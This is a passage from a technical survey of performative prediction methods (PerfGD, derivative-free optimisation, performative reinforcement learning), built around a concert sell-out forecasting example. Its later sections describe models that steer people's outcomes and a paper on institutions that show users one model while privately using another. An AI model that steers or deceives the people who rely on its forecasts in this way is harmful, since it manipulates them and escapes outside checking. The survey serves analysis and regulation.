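Estimating the slope takes a lot of data. If the website announced 55% in half the weeks and 65% in the other half, the standard error of the PerfGD gradient at 60% would fall to 0.06 after about 1,300 weeks. REINFORCE needed about the same number with forecasts of the same spread. Announcing 40% and 80% instead would reduce this to a little over 300 weeks, but only if the response is linear between those two forecasts.

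PerfGD's estimate also includes the effect of anything else that changed between the periods it compares. If the summer season had raised the chance of a sell-out by 3 points just as the website moved its forecast from 55% to 60%, the measured slope would be 0.9 and the influence term 0.18, three times too large. REINFORCE randomly draws high and low forecasts in every season, so the season adds noise to its estimate but no bias.

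### Many parameters and slow responses

PerfGD has to estimate one slope for each of the model's parameters. It does this by solving a system of equations built from past deployments, which requires at least as many past deployments as parameters. This is feasible for a spam filter with two parameters but not for a language model with 14 billion.

*How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021), a second paper by the same researchers, suggests a way around the problem. Most people react to a simple summary, such as a credit score, rather than to a model's individual parameters, so a developer can estimate the response to the score and use the chain rule to get the gradient for the parameters. A published probability is this kind of summary. If readers respond to it in a similar way across questions, estimating one slope could be enough, however many parameters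 the forecaster has.

The paper's main subject is people who respond slowly. Suppose the chance of a sell-out moves only halfway each week from its previous value towards f(p). A 10-point rise in the forecast then adds 1.5 points in the first week and eventually 3 points. A website that took the first week's response as final would estimate a slope of 0.15 and an influence term of 0.03, half the correct size. The slow-response version of PerfGD estimates two slopes, one with respect to the forecast (0.15) and one with respect to last week's chance (0.5), and combines them:

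long-term slope = 0.15/(1 − 0.5) = 0.3

The website gets the long-term answer without keeping each forecast up until readers have finished adjusting. But it has to estimate twice as many slopes, so it needs at least twice as many past deployments.

### How far stable models fell short

The simplest example from Izzo and colleagues amounts to setting one price. At price q, average demand is a − bq and average revenue is aq − bq², which peaks at q = a/(2b). The ordinary gradient treats demand as fixed, so following it raises the price until average demand reaches zero at q = a/b, twice the optimal price. If average demand is 100 − 10q, for instance, the price rises to 10 and revenue falls to zero, whereas a price of 5 would earn 250 on average.

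The pricing experiment had five goods, with prices between 0 and 5 and demand that fell as prices rose. PerfGD has no history at first, so it begins with a few ordinary gradient steps. Here those steps led away from the best prices, and PerfGD turned back once it could estimate how demand responded to prices. Ordinary gradient descent settled on prices that brought in less revenue than PerfGD's. Full retraining, which finds the best model for the latest data before each deployment, kept every price at the maximum.

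In the spam experiment, spammers altered a feature of their emails to suit the filter and ordinary senders did not. PerfGD ended with a loss about 9% lower than ordinary gradient descent did. Full retraining alternated between two much worse filters.

The largest gain came in a regression experiment, where PerfGD's loss was less than a tenth of the loss at the stable point. The model predicted y as θx, and deploying it made the true slope a₀ + a₁θ. Izzo and colleagues included a penalty on large parameters in the loss, and the gap depends on it. Without the penalty, the model's slope at the stable point would match the true slope it produces. Its only error would be the random noise in y, which no model can avoid, so the stable point would be optimal. For yes-or-no forecasts, the stable point and the optimum differ even without a penalty, because an event becomes easier or harder to predict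 as its probability changes.

All these experiments used synthetic data, with outcomes drawn from the families of distributions that PerfGD assumed. They show that a stable point can be a poor substitute for the optimum and that PerfGD can find the optimum when its assumptions hold. They don't test whether real populations fit those assumptions. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no dataset that records how a real population responded to a range of deployed models.

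### Differentiating through the response

*Optimal Classification under Performative Distribution Shift* (Cyffers, Atif and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the developer knows how the model shifts each outcome, but no longer requires them to know the outcome's distribution.

Suppose the concert website forecasts the number of tickets sold. It announces m, and sales are z = u + 0.3m, where u is the part of demand that does not depend on the forecast. Let the score be −(z − m)²/2. The derivative of the score with respect to sales is m − z, and raising the forecast by one ticket raises sales by 0.3. The influence term is therefore the average of 0.3(m − z), whatever the distribution of u. PerfGD's general formula instead multiplies the score by the gradient of a log-probability, which gives the right answer only if the website has assumed the right distribution for u.

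The new estimate is also less noisy, because it uses how the score changes with the outcome and not just the score's value. Cyffers and colleagues calculate the variances of both estimates for normally distributed outcomes and a squared-error score. The table gives the ratio of the score-function estimate's variance to the new estimate's variance when the forecast equals the average outcome.

| Number of quantities forecast | No baseline | Best constant baseline |
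|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.75 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 42 | 6 |
| 100 | 2,652 | 51 |

The multiples are even larger when the forecast differs from the average. In a simulation with seven features, two of which responded to the model, the score-function version was unstable in some settings and slower in the rest. Cyffers and colleagues also tried estimating the shift from successive deployments instead of supplying it. They got very similar results but have no proof that this version converges.

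They also prove that, for a class of classification problems, the expected score has a single peak however strongly people respond, provided that the response makes classification harder. Similarly, when the response to a forecast is a straight line, the expected score has a single peak if the line slopes downward, however steeply.

The method does not carry over directly to yes-or-no events. Suppose we model a concert by drawing a number u evenly between 0 and 1, and the concert sells out if u is below f(p). Raising the forecast from 60% to 61% then changes the result for only 3 concerts in 1,000. For almost every u, a small enough change in the forecast alters nothing, so the derivative is zero and the average of the derivatives is zero too. But the few concerts that do change each raise the score by about 0.2, so the average score rises by about 0.003 × 0.2 = 0.0006 when the forecast rises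 by 0.01. That is a rate of 0.06, which is the missing influence term. Cyffers and colleagues avoid this problem in classification by assuming that the share of each class is fixed and only the features move. That assumption suits a spam filter, but it doesn't suit a forecast that can cause a bank run, because the forecast changes how likely the run is.

### Fitting the response first

PerfGD updates its estimate of the response at every step, whereas a two-stage method explores first, fits a model of the response, and then calculates the optimum. As Kehrenberg and colleagues describe it, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic took the two-stage approach in 2021 for responses that shift or stretch a fixed distribution in proportion to the model's parameters. Lin and Zrnic later studied the general "plug-in" version, in which the developer deploys a range of models, chooses the best-fitting response from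 some family, and optimises as if that response were the true one.

The concert website could announce 50% for 1,000 concerts and 70% for another 1,000. If the observed sell-out rates were exact, it would recover the line f(p) = 0.42 + 0.3p and the optimum of 67.5%. But sampling error gives the estimated slope a standard error of about 0.11. Suppose the website has the fixed point right and only the slope wrong. A slope one standard error too low gives a forecast of 63%, and one standard error too high gives 83%. The second forecast scores −0.247, worse than the −0.24 from staying at 60%. Any slope estimate above 0.375 leads to a forecast that scores worse than 60% does, and the chance of such an estimate is about one in four. When the possible gain is small, using a rough estimate of the response can do more harm than ignoring the response.

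Collecting more data reduces this statistical error but not the error from fitting the wrong kind of curve. In the bank-run example, a newspaper might try forecasts of 10% and 90%, find that both come true, and fit the straight line f(p) = p. If this line were right, every forecast would come true, and 0% and 100% would both get a perfect score of zero. They actually score −0.081 and −0.054. More data at 10% and 90% would not reveal the mistake.

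Even so, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner conclude that a slightly wrong model can beat a model-free method when data are scarce. The statistical error of a plug-in method, which relies on such a model, shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so four times the data halves it. The model-free search they compare it with slows sharply as the number of parameters grows. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a cautious variant by Xue and Sun, which optimises for the worst case among responses close to the fitted one.

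Past records can sometimes replace the exploration if people respond only to their own prediction and the fitted model takes that prediction as an input. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner warn that this can fail when one deterministic model made all the predictions. A person's other features then determine their prediction, so the data may not be enough to separate the effects of the two. Randomising the predictions solves this problem.

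### Deploying nearby models to measure the slope

PerfGD estimates the response only from past changes in its own forecast, so it can get stuck where the ordinary gradient is zero. Suppose the concert website has settled at 60% after training by regression, and then switches to PerfGD. PerfGD starts with ordinary gradient steps, which average zero here, so the forecast stays at 60% and the website gets no data on how sales respond to other forecasts. PerfGD's equations then give a slope of zero, so the forecast still doesn't move. Sampling noise would move it slightly, but the estimated slope would be mostly noise. The convergence proof by Izzo and colleagues excludes this case by assuming that the estimated gradient stays above some minimum size until the algorithm stops.

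*Adaptive Gradient-Based Methods for a Broader Class of Optimization Problems* (Hamaguchi, Hikima and colleagues, 2026) removes this assumption by creating the variation deliberately. At every step, the method deploys the current model and two altered copies for each parameter, one with the parameter slightly higher and one with it slightly lower. If the concert website announced 55%, 60% and 65%, and the sell-out rates were 58.5%, 60% and 61.5%, the estimated response would be the 3-point difference between the outer two rates divided by the 10-point difference between their forecasts, or 0.3. The rest of the update is the same as in PerfGD. The convergence proof covers yes-or-no outcomes and counts, as well as normal distributions.

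They compared the methods on four synthetic problems. In one, the ordinary gradient was zero at the start but the full gradient was not. PerfGD, ordinary gradient descent and full retraining stayed near their starting scores. The plug-in method improved and then stalled, because it had fitted the wrong kind of model to the response. The new method came close to the optimum, as did a derivative-free method, which compares the scores of altered models without modelling the response. The plug-in method was fastest on the simplest problem, where its assumptions were correct.

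The extra reliability takes many deployments. A model with n parameters needs 2n + 1 per update, or five for the two-parameter spam filter. Hamaguchi and colleagues reduce this number by storing the slopes and remeasuring one parameter at a time. This version also did well in the experiments, but they have not proved that it converges. They acknowledge that the estimates become unreliable when the data respond only weakly to the model, because the measured difference between two altered models is then mostly noise.

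### Learning or steering

All these methods aim for the performative optimum, consistent with Izzo and colleagues' view that a stable point is only a substitute. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers because the data that result from deploying a stable model never contradict it, even if another model would do much better.

But how would the other model do better? Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's division into learning (the change in score on the old data) and steering (the further change when the data respond) gives the answer. For the concert website, moving from 60% to 67.5% divides up as follows:

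learning: −0.2456 − (−0.2400) = −0.0056

steering: −0.2378 − (−0.2456) = +0.0079

The new forecast is less accurate for the old chance of a sell-out, but it gains more by changing that chance than it loses in accuracy. The same is true whenever a method improves on a stable point. A stable model is by definition the best one for the data it produces, so learning from that data cannot improve it further, and all of the improvement must come from steering the data.

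In the abstract of their second paper, Izzo and colleagues openly describe the aim as a model that "induces a favorable data distribution" and also performs well on it. In the pricing experiment, steering the data means charging less so that more people buy, which few would object to. For a bank, a favourable distribution might be one in which it is easy to tell who will default, and applicants have no reason to want that.

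*Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction* (Sanguino Bautiste, Kehrenberg and colleagues, 2026) extends the concern to an institution that shows people one model and uses another. In its loan example, applicants belong to one of two groups, and the forecast for each group affects whether its members repay. Suppose that forecasts of 50% for everyone would lead to repayment rates of 60% in the first group and 40% in the second, and that each point a forecast moves away from 50% shifts that group's rate by 0.3 points in the same direction. The table shows the first group's results. The second group's figures mirror them, and the scores apply to both.

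| Bank's approach | Forecast shown to applicants | Forecast the bank uses | Share who repay | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable model | 64.3% | 64.3% | 64.3% | −0.230 |
| Performative optimum | 75% | 75% | 67.5% | −0.225 |
| Two separate models | 100% | 75% | 75% | −0.1875 |

A bank that uses one model has to give up some accuracy to steer people. If it uses separate models for its private forecasts and for what it tells people, it can keep the private forecasts exactly right while telling one group that they are certain to repay and the other that they are certain not to. Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues prove that separating the models lowers the institution's risk in general. They also let the institution treat deception as harmful to itself, for example because users might leave, but found that this did not protect users enough. They call for regulation that holds institutions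 accountable for such practices.

An outsider would find it hard to check even an honest attempt to reach the optimum. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that the data a model produced are enough to verify that it is stable, but verifying that it is optimal requires knowing how every other model would have done. If the concert website publishes a forecast of 67.5% and then 62.25% of concerts sell out, its records look the same as those of a website that simply overestimates.

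A developer's gain from steering depends on how many people respond. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use the term "performative power" for the largest average change a firm can cause in people's data by changing its algorithm, and show that this power limits how much more the firm can gain than it would from ordinary learning. The gain can fall faster than the firm's influence. For example, cutting the slope of the concert response from 0.3 to 0.1 cuts the gain from about 0.0023 to 0.0001.

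A developer who has measured the response does not have to use it to steer the outcome. The website could use the same fitted line that gives its optimum to calculate the fixed point, 60%, and publish that instead.

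## Derivative-free methods: deploying altered models and comparing their scores

PerfGD has to model how people respond, using data from past deployments. Derivative-free (zeroth-order) methods need only the score. They alter the model's parameters slightly, deploy the altered model, record its score, and move the parameters towards the alterations that scored higher. An altered model's score includes the effect of deploying it, so these methods optimise the full expected score J.

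For example, the concert website could announce 70% for many weeks and 50% for many others. The average scores would be −0.238 and −0.25. Dividing their difference by the distance between the forecasts gives

(−0.238 + 0.25)/0.2 = 0.06

which is the gradient that REINFORCE and PerfGD find at 60%. If readers ignored the forecast and the chance stayed at 60%, both forecasts would average −0.25 and the difference would be zero.

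### From altered models to a gradient

A model with d parameters has d slopes to estimate, and testing them one at a time takes 2d deployments. Most derivative-free methods instead alter all the parameters at once. Let u be a random direction of length 1, δ the size of the alteration, and S(θ) the score observed after deploying parameters θ. The two standard estimates of the gradient are

one-point: (d/δ) S(θ + δu) u

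two-point: (d/2δ) [S(θ + δu) − S(θ − δu)] u

The factor d is there because a random direction captures, on average, only a fraction 1/d of the gradient.

With one parameter, u is either +1 or −1. At 60% with δ = 0.1, the one-point estimate averages −2.38 when the website announces 70% and +2.5 when it announces 50%. The average of the two is 0.06, but each number mostly reflects the size of the score and depends little on its slope.

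Gaussian smoothing draws each component of u from a standard normal distribution and replaces J with its average over nearby models, J_μ(θ) = E[J(θ + μu)]. The gradient of this average is

∇J_μ(θ) = E[J(θ + μu) u]/μ

This formula comes from applying the log-derivative identity to noise in the parameters. We treat the altered parameters x = θ + μu as the sampled output. They follow a normal distribution with mean θ and standard deviation μ, so ∇log π(x) = (x − θ)/μ² = u/μ. Multiplying this by the reward J(x) and averaging gives the formula. The concert website's only parameter is its forecast, so its one-point update with μ = 0.05 is the same as the earlier REINFORCE update.

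A baseline therefore helps here too. Hikima and Takeda (2024), in *Zeroth-Order Methods for Nonconvex Stochastic Problems with Decision-Dependent Distributions*, subtract a constant from the score and show that the estimate is least noisy when the constant is close to the current model's average score. To avoid extra deployments, they estimate that average by scoring the current model on data from recent deployments, giving more weight to data from models with similar parameters. For instance, the concert website could score a 60% forecast on the weeks when it announced 58% or 63%.

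Smoothing introduces a small error because J_μ differs from J. In general, the error shrinks as the alterations get smaller. In the concert example, J_μ and J have the same gradient because J is quadratic.

### Why two scores cannot share their outcomes

If the model does not affect the data, a developer can score both altered models on the same data. For example, the website could score forecasts of 59% and 61% for the same concert. The difference in score divided by 0.02 is +0.8 if the concert sells out and −1.2 if it doesn't, which is the regression gradient at 60%. The random outcome affects both scores in nearly the same way, so most of the randomness cancels however close the forecasts are.

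If readers do respond, the website has to publish each forecast for a different concert and wait for the result. The randomness no longer cancels, and dividing by a smaller gap magnifies it. The table shows the noise in a two-point estimate from one concert per forecast, and how many weeks of concerts would reduce the standard error to 0.06, the size of the gradient.

| Forecasts compared | Standard deviation of one estimate | Weeks needed |
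|---|---|---|
| 50% and 70% | 0.97 | about 520 |
| 55% and 65% | 1.54 | about 1,320 |
| 59% and 61% | 6.96 | about 26,900 |

Deploying only the altered model, then scoring both it and the original on the resulting data, gives a biased gradient estimate, as Liu, Li and Wai (2024) point out in *Two-timescale Derivative Free Optimization for Performative Prediction with Markovian Data*. In the concert example, the bias removes exactly the influence term. When the website announces 70%, 63% of concerts sell out. On those outcomes the 70% forecast averages −0.238, and the original 60% forecast would have averaged −0.234. When the website announces 50%, the averages are −0.25 for the 50% forecast and −0.246 for the 60% forecast. The 60% forecast scores 0.004 higher both times, so the estimated gradient is zero, which is the accuracy term alone. As with FutureWorld's rollouts, both forecasts are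 scored on the same outcome, so they gain equally from whatever made that outcome more predictable.

Hikima and Takeda (2025), in *Zeroth-Order Gradient Estimators under Decision-Dependent Noise*, work out how large the alterations should be. For two-point estimates averaged over N random directions of length 1, their bound on the squared error includes two terms that pull in opposite directions. Leaving out constant factors, these are

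noise: σ²d²/(δ²N)

smoothing error: M²δ²

where σ² bounds the variance of a single score and M is the fastest rate at which the gradient of J can change. Smaller alterations reduce the smoothing error but increase the noise, so the best size is a compromise. With data that do not respond, a developer can avoid this compromise by making the alterations very small.

They also find that trying many directions once each works better than trying a few directions many times. Each new direction comes with new outcomes, so using more directions averages out the randomness of both the outcomes and the directions.

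They tested this on a simulated shop that sets prices for 30 products, with some parameters taken from Japanese supermarket data. Each method could observe 5,000 outcomes. Two-point estimates with random directions earned the highest average profit in five of the six weeks tested, and the plain one-point estimate earned the lowest in all six. In one week in May, the profits were 50.2 and 29.4, respectively. In a second experiment, on loan decisions with 12 parameters, altering one parameter at a time did about as well as random directions, although random directions are better in theory. The theory compares worst cases, which may not predict results on a small problem with a limited number of outcomes.

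### When the data adapt gradually

Liu and colleagues study the harder case in which people take time to respond. Suppose again that the chance of a sell-out moves only halfway towards f(p) each week. The chance starts at 60%, and the website announces 70%.

| Week at 70% | Chance of a sell-out | Average score | Gradient from comparison with 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.5% | −0.2440 | 0.030 |
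| 2 | 62.25% | −0.2410 | 0.045 |
| 3 | 62.6% | −0.2395 | 0.053 |
| Long run | 63% | −0.2380 | 0.060 |

The usual remedy for these low early estimates is to wait until the data settle and throw away the early scores. Their algorithm, DFO(λ), uses the early scores but gives them less weight. It works in rounds:

1. Pick a random direction u and an alteration size δ.
2. Deploy the altered model several times in a row, keeping the same u.
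3. After each deployment, move the parameters by the one-point estimate times a step size η and a weight. The weight is 1 for the last deployment in the round, λ for the one before, λ² for the one before that, and so on.
4. Start a new round with a new direction, a smaller δ and a smaller η.

Setting λ = 0 gives the usual remedy, which uses only the last score. Rounds get longer during training, but only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of rounds.

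"Two-timescale" refers to the different speeds at which δ and η shrink. A smaller δ reduces the smoothing error but makes the estimates noisier, so the steps have to shrink faster than the alterations for the noise to average out. Over a million rounds, δ falls by a factor of 10 and η by a factor of 10,000.

They prove that the gradient of J at the models visited becomes small on average. Reducing its typical length to ε takes a number of samples proportional to d²ε⁻⁶, apart from a logarithmic factor. The proof requires J to be smooth, the scores to be bounded, and the data to settle quickly enough under any fixed model, but it does not require the response to have any particular form. When the data do not respond, derivative-free methods need about dε⁻⁴ samples, so halving ε takes 16 times as many samples rather than 64.

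A small gradient does not guarantee a good model. In the bank-run example, small alterations can still lead to the lower of the two peaks.

The experiments were all synthetic. In the simplest, the model had one parameter, which started at 6 and had a best value of 4. The ordinary gradient was zero at about 3.36. DFO(λ) approached a point where the full gradient was zero, at close to the predicted rate. Ordinary gradient descent and the biased estimate that scores two models on the same data did not. An unbiased two-point estimate also worked but used twice as many samples per update. With a larger λ, DFO(λ) progressed faster at first but fluctuated more later.

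In a pricing problem with five goods, DFO(λ) earned more than ordinary gradient descent and more than a version that did not wait for customers to adjust. In a regression problem, it came close to the best score, while a two-stage method that used 10,000 samples to fit the response scored worse.

Liu and colleagues also mention a privacy advantage. Their method needs only the score, whereas methods that estimate the response need detailed data on how people react.

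### Faster rates and scores with kinks

The table compares how many samples later methods need to reduce the gradient's length to ε, leaving out constants. "Very smooth" means the curvature of J also changes gradually.

| Method | Smooth J | Very smooth J |
|---|---|---|
| DFO(λ), 2024 | d²ε⁻⁶ | not given |
| One-point with reused data, 2024 | d^(9/2)ε⁻⁶ | not given |
| One parameter at a time, 2025 | d³ε⁻⁶ | d^(5/2)ε⁻⁵ |
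| Many random directions, 2025 | d²ε⁻⁶ | d²ε⁻⁵ |
| Last score as baseline, 2026 | d²ε⁻⁶ | d²ε^(−9/2) |

DFO(λ) looks as good as the later methods for smooth J, but its bound also grows with the sixth power of the largest possible loss. That would matter for the logarithmic score but not for the Brier score. The later methods in the table only require the scores to have bounded variance, but their proofs assume that the data respond immediately.

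The last row comes from Liu, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Non-Smooth Non-Convex Optimization with Decision-Dependent Distributions*. Their one-point estimate uses the previous deployment's score as a baseline:

(d/δ) [S_t − S_(t−1)] u_t

The previous score does not depend on the new direction u_t, so subtracting it leaves the average unchanged. The concert website would compare each week's score with the previous week's, so it would need only one new concert per update.

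The same paper gives the first explicit guarantee for this kind of problem when J has kinks. Suppose readers respond to the concert forecast as before up to 65% but do not respond to any further increase. The slope of J is then +0.02 just below 65% and −0.07 just above it. J peaks at 65%, but the slope is not close to zero on either side, so a method that searches for a small gradient would not detect the peak. The guarantee is instead for finding a point where some weighted average of the gradients within a distance δ has length at most ε, which takes about d²δ⁻³ε⁻³ samples. It still assumes that J has no jumps, so it does not cover the intensive-care unit that starts extra treatment at a threshold.

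In simulations with 30 prices, the two-point version of this method earned between 0.8% and 2% more than the best earlier method in each of four weeks. The version with one new deployment per update beat the older one-point method by 4% to 19%. The second comparison is more useful to a developer who can deploy only one model at a time, because reusing the last score as a baseline takes almost no extra effort.

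*Complexity Guarantees for Zeroth-Order Methods via Exponentially-Shifted Gaussian Smoothing* (Wang, Chakraborty and Shanbhag, 2026) changes the distribution of the alterations. For convex losses with kinks, this cuts the number of updates from about d²ε⁻² to dε⁻², where ε is now the distance from the best achievable score, but the number of loss evaluations stays at d²ε⁻². The change saves work when each update takes a lot of computation, but it doesn't reduce the feedback a forecaster needs from its readers.

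### Using all the data from a deployment

Besides producing a score, each deployment shows the website which concerts sold out, and the website can use those outcomes to score forecasts it never published. These scores leave out the influence those forecasts would have had on readers, but if there is a limit on how strongly readers respond, the resulting error is limited too.

Suppose the website announces 60% for long enough to learn that 60% of concerts sell out, and knows that the slope of f is always between −0.3 and 0.3. A forecast of 90% would average −0.33 on these outcomes. Publishing it could change the chance of a sell-out by at most 9 percentage points, and a sell-out adds 0.8 to its score, so its average score once published is at most −0.33 + 0.072 = −0.258. That is worse than the −0.24 from 60%, so the website can rule out 90% without trying it. The same calculation rules out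 every forecast below 56.25% or above 75%, but not the optimum, 67.5%.

Jagadeesan and colleagues built a search method on this idea in 2022. They treat the task as a bandit problem, in which a learner finds out how good options are by trying them. Their "zooming" algorithm concentrates its deployments on the models that could still be best. Unlike a gradient method, such a search can find the highest peak even if it starts near a lower one. But Hikima and Takeda note that the complexity of such methods grows exponentially with the number of parameters, d, compared with d² for the best gradient estimates.

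### Why sampling outputs is cheaper

Even a bound that grows as d² is too high for a large model. Going from one parameter to 30 multiplies the bound by 900, and for a language model with 14 billion parameters, d² is about 2 × 10²⁰. Real problems can be easier than these worst-case bounds, but the experiments described here used between 1 and 30 parameters.

REINFORCE on a published forecast doesn't have this problem, because it puts the noise in the output. Suppose a model has d parameters and its forecast is centred on m(θ). If the website samples forecasts around m(θ) with standard deviation 0.05, the update is

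(score − b) × (x − m)/0.0025 × ∇m(θ)

The website has to learn only one number from its readers, the rate at which the score changes with the forecast. It can calculate ∇m(θ), the effect of each parameter on the forecast, without publishing anything.

A derivative-free method does not use the developer's knowledge of the model, so it has to estimate the effect of every parameter from the scores. Suppose ∇m(θ) has length 1 and the website adds noise with standard deviation 0.05 to each of the d parameters instead of to the forecast. The forecast then varies by the same amount as before, and the update along ∇m(θ) is the same as REINFORCE's. Alterations in the d − 1 directions perpendicular to ∇m(θ) do not change the forecast, but the update still multiplies them by a random score. Each of these directions therefore adds about as much noise as the direction of ∇m(θ). If estimating the gradient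 takes about 1,300 weeks with one parameter, it takes about 1.3 million weeks with 1,000 parameters.

The worst-case bounds grow with d² because many small alterations can also add up to a large change in the model. The developer then has to make each alteration smaller as the number of parameters grows, which magnifies the noise further.

Sampling outputs has its own source of noise when each output has many sampled parts, such as the words in a long chain of reasoning. But this noise depends on how much the model samples, so a larger model that samples the same amount isn't necessarily noisier.

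Altering the parameters has one advantage. Readers may respond to how a model tends to forecast, as well as to individual forecasts. A comparison of sampled forecasts would miss that response, but the altered model's score will eventually include it if the website keeps the model deployed for long enough. This is one reason to use a zeroth-order method for policies too.

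## Performative policy gradient: when the world responds to the policy as a whole

Readers can respond to a forecaster's general behaviour as well as to the forecast in front of them. If the concert website usually announces high numbers, people may get into the habit of booking early, even in a week when the number is lower. To separate the two responses, let x be this week's forecast and m the average forecast that the website's model gives, and suppose that

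chance of a sell-out = 0.6 + 0.1(x − 0.6) + 0.2(m − 0.6)

If the website always publishes its average, x equals m, and this becomes the earlier response function, which has a slope of 0.3. The fixed point is still 60%, the optimum 67.5%, and the gradient of the expected score at 60% is 0.06.

REINFORCE captures only a third of that gradient. When a model whose average forecast m is 60% samples a forecast of 65%, the chance rises by 0.5 points instead of 1.5, because one draw leaves m unchanged. Comparing sampled forecasts therefore gives a slope of 0.1, and the average update is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. As training moves m, readers' habits change, and the scores change with them. This change affects high and low draws alike, so the update leaves out its effect.

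The earlier proof that REINFORCE follows the full gradient relied on P(y | x) not containing the model's parameters. Here the parameters set m, and m affects the outcome directly. The update therefore leaves out

E[S(x, y)∇log P(y | x)] = 0.2(2m − 1)

which is 0.04 at 60%. The table keeps the total slope at 0.3 and changes only how it divides between the two responses. The performative optimum is 67.5% in every row.

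| Slope for this week's forecast | Slope for the average forecast | REINFORCE settles at | Chance of a sell-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 67.5% | 62.25% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 64.0% | 61.2% |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 61.7% | 60.5% |
| 0 | 0.3 | 60.0% | 60.0% |

In the last row, the forecaster has as much influence as ever, but REINFORCE ends where regression does.

### Telling the two responses apart

*Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2022) studies the case with only the first response, where a person's outcome depends on their features and on the prediction or decision they receive, but not on the rule that produced it. Each person's best forecast can then be found separately. From records of randomly assigned decisions, a developer can learn one model of the outcomes that serves many objectives, such as predicting graduation accurately or getting more pupils to graduate.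 This requires only supervised learning and no assumption about the form of the response.

The assumption fails for a navigation app, because a driver's journey time depends on what the app recommends to everyone else as well as to that driver. It fails for the concert website too. If the website picks 50% or 70% at random each week, its average forecast is 60%, and the concerts sell out 59% and 61% of the time, respectively. A straight line through those results has a slope of 0.1, and the best forecast for that line is 61.25%. Once the website publishes 61.25% every week, habits shift slightly, and a new experiment around that average would recommend about 61.6%. Repeating this leads to 61.7%, where REINFORCE settles. To measure the other slope, the website would have to hold its average at different levels for long enough that habits change.

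REINFORCE can recover the missing part if readers learn the average from past forecasts. Suppose they go by the previous ten weeks. Raising this week's forecast by 1 point then raises the chance of a sell-out by 0.1 points now and by 0.02 points in each of the next ten weeks. If training rewards a forecast with its own week's score plus the next ten, the average update at 60% is

0.02 + 10 × (0.02 × 0.2) = 0.06

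This is the full gradient, but the extra scores are mostly noise, so the website would need roughly eleven times as many weeks of data. YouTube's reward also credited an output with its delayed effects, because it counted several hours of later viewing. The remedy doesn't work if people learn about the model other than through its published forecasts, for example by reading a description of it or running a copy, because the model's parameters then affect readers' habits without changing those habits through a published forecast.

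### Rewards and transitions that depend on the policy

*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) gives a general framework for such responses. Reinforcement learning usually describes a task by its states, the actions available in each, the rewards, and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next. The policy chooses the actions, while the rewards and transition probabilities stay fixed. In performative reinforcement learning, both the rewards and the transition probabilities may change with the deployed policy.

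The value V(π′, π) is the expected total reward from following policy π′ in the environment that results from deploying π, discounted by a factor γ per step. A policy π is performatively optimal if it maximises V(π, π), which accounts for its effect on the environment. It is performatively stable if no policy π′ does better than π in the environment that π produces, meaning V(π′, π) ≤ V(π, π) for every π′.

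A stable policy in this sense does not have to publish a fixed point. The stable policy for the concert website publishes 61.7%, because no other forecast scores better while readers' habits stay as that policy has made them. Readers' response to a single forecast is part of the environment, so even a stable policy exploits it, though it does not exploit their response to the policy as a whole.

Mandal and colleagues show the difference with one state and two actions. If the policy chooses action a with probability θ, then a pays ½ − εθ and b pays ½ + εθ, where ε is a small positive number. Whenever θ is above zero, b pays more, so the stable policy always chooses b. It earns ½ per step. But choosing a some of the time raises what b pays, and the average reward is

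½ + εθ(1 − 2θ)

which peaks at θ = ¼ with a value of ½ + ε/8. With ε = 0.2, the optimum earns 0.525 per step and the stable policy 0.5.

They also analyse repeated retraining, in which each new policy is the best one for the environment the previous policy produced. Their proof that this converges to a stable policy requires a penalty for concentrating on a few states and actions. The required strength of the penalty grows with 1/(1 − γ)⁴, which is 10,000 at γ = 0.9. Convergence isn't guaranteed in general. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, had already studied environments that depend on the agent's policy, such as a game in which someone predicts the agent's choice. In their setting, there is always a policy that is best given the environment's response to it, but in some cases a learning agent normally can't converge to that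 policy or any other.

### The two extra terms in PePG

Basu, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Policy Gradient*, aim for the optimum instead. Their method, PePG, follows the gradient of V(π, π), which they write as

∇V = E[Σ γᵗ (A(sₜ, aₜ)[∇log π(aₜ | sₜ) + ∇log P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)] + ∇r(sₜ, aₜ))]

Here s, a and r are the state, action and reward, t is the time step, and P gives the transition probabilities. The advantage A(s, a) is how much better action a is than the policy's average choice in state s. The ∇log π term is the ordinary policy gradient. The ∇log P term accounts for the policy's effect on the transition probabilities, and the ∇r term accounts for its effect on the rewards.

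The two-action example needs only the reward term. At θ = 10% and ε = 0.2, the reward is 0.48 for action a and 0.52 for b, so the ordinary gradient with respect to θ is −0.04 and training would make a less likely. Raising θ also changes the rewards, at an average rate of 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.16. The full gradient is therefore +0.12, and training moves θ towards the optimum at 25%. In the concert example, the reward is the score, and ∇r adds the missing 0.04.

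The formula's transition term is flawed, at least in the paper's February 2026 version, because its weight, A(sₜ, aₜ), does not depend on the next state. For a given state and action, the weight acts like a baseline, and its product with ∇log P averages zero. The term can capture the effect of changed transitions only if its weight reflects how good the next state is. PePG's algorithm avoids the problem because it estimates the advantage from the rewards that followed, which do depend on the next state.

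To use PePG, a developer has to know how the environment responds to the policy. The algorithm collects runs, adds up their rewards and fits a network that predicts future reward. It has no step for estimating ∇log P or ∇r, so the developer has to supply both from a differentiable model of the response. For the concert website, the developer would need to know that raising the average forecast by one point adds 0.2 points to the chance of a sell-out. They could estimate this slope by comparing past deployments, as PerfGD does, but would have to wait for readers' habits to change before each comparison.

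### How close PePG gets to the optimum

*Performative Policy Gradient* (ICML 2026) proves that the best policy PePG finds falls short of the optimum by at most ε plus a gap that further training doesn't remove. The theorems assume bounded rewards, an environment that changes smoothly with the policy, and deployed policies that visit the states an optimal policy would visit. This result is weaker than the conference abstract's claim that PePG converges to performatively optimal policies.

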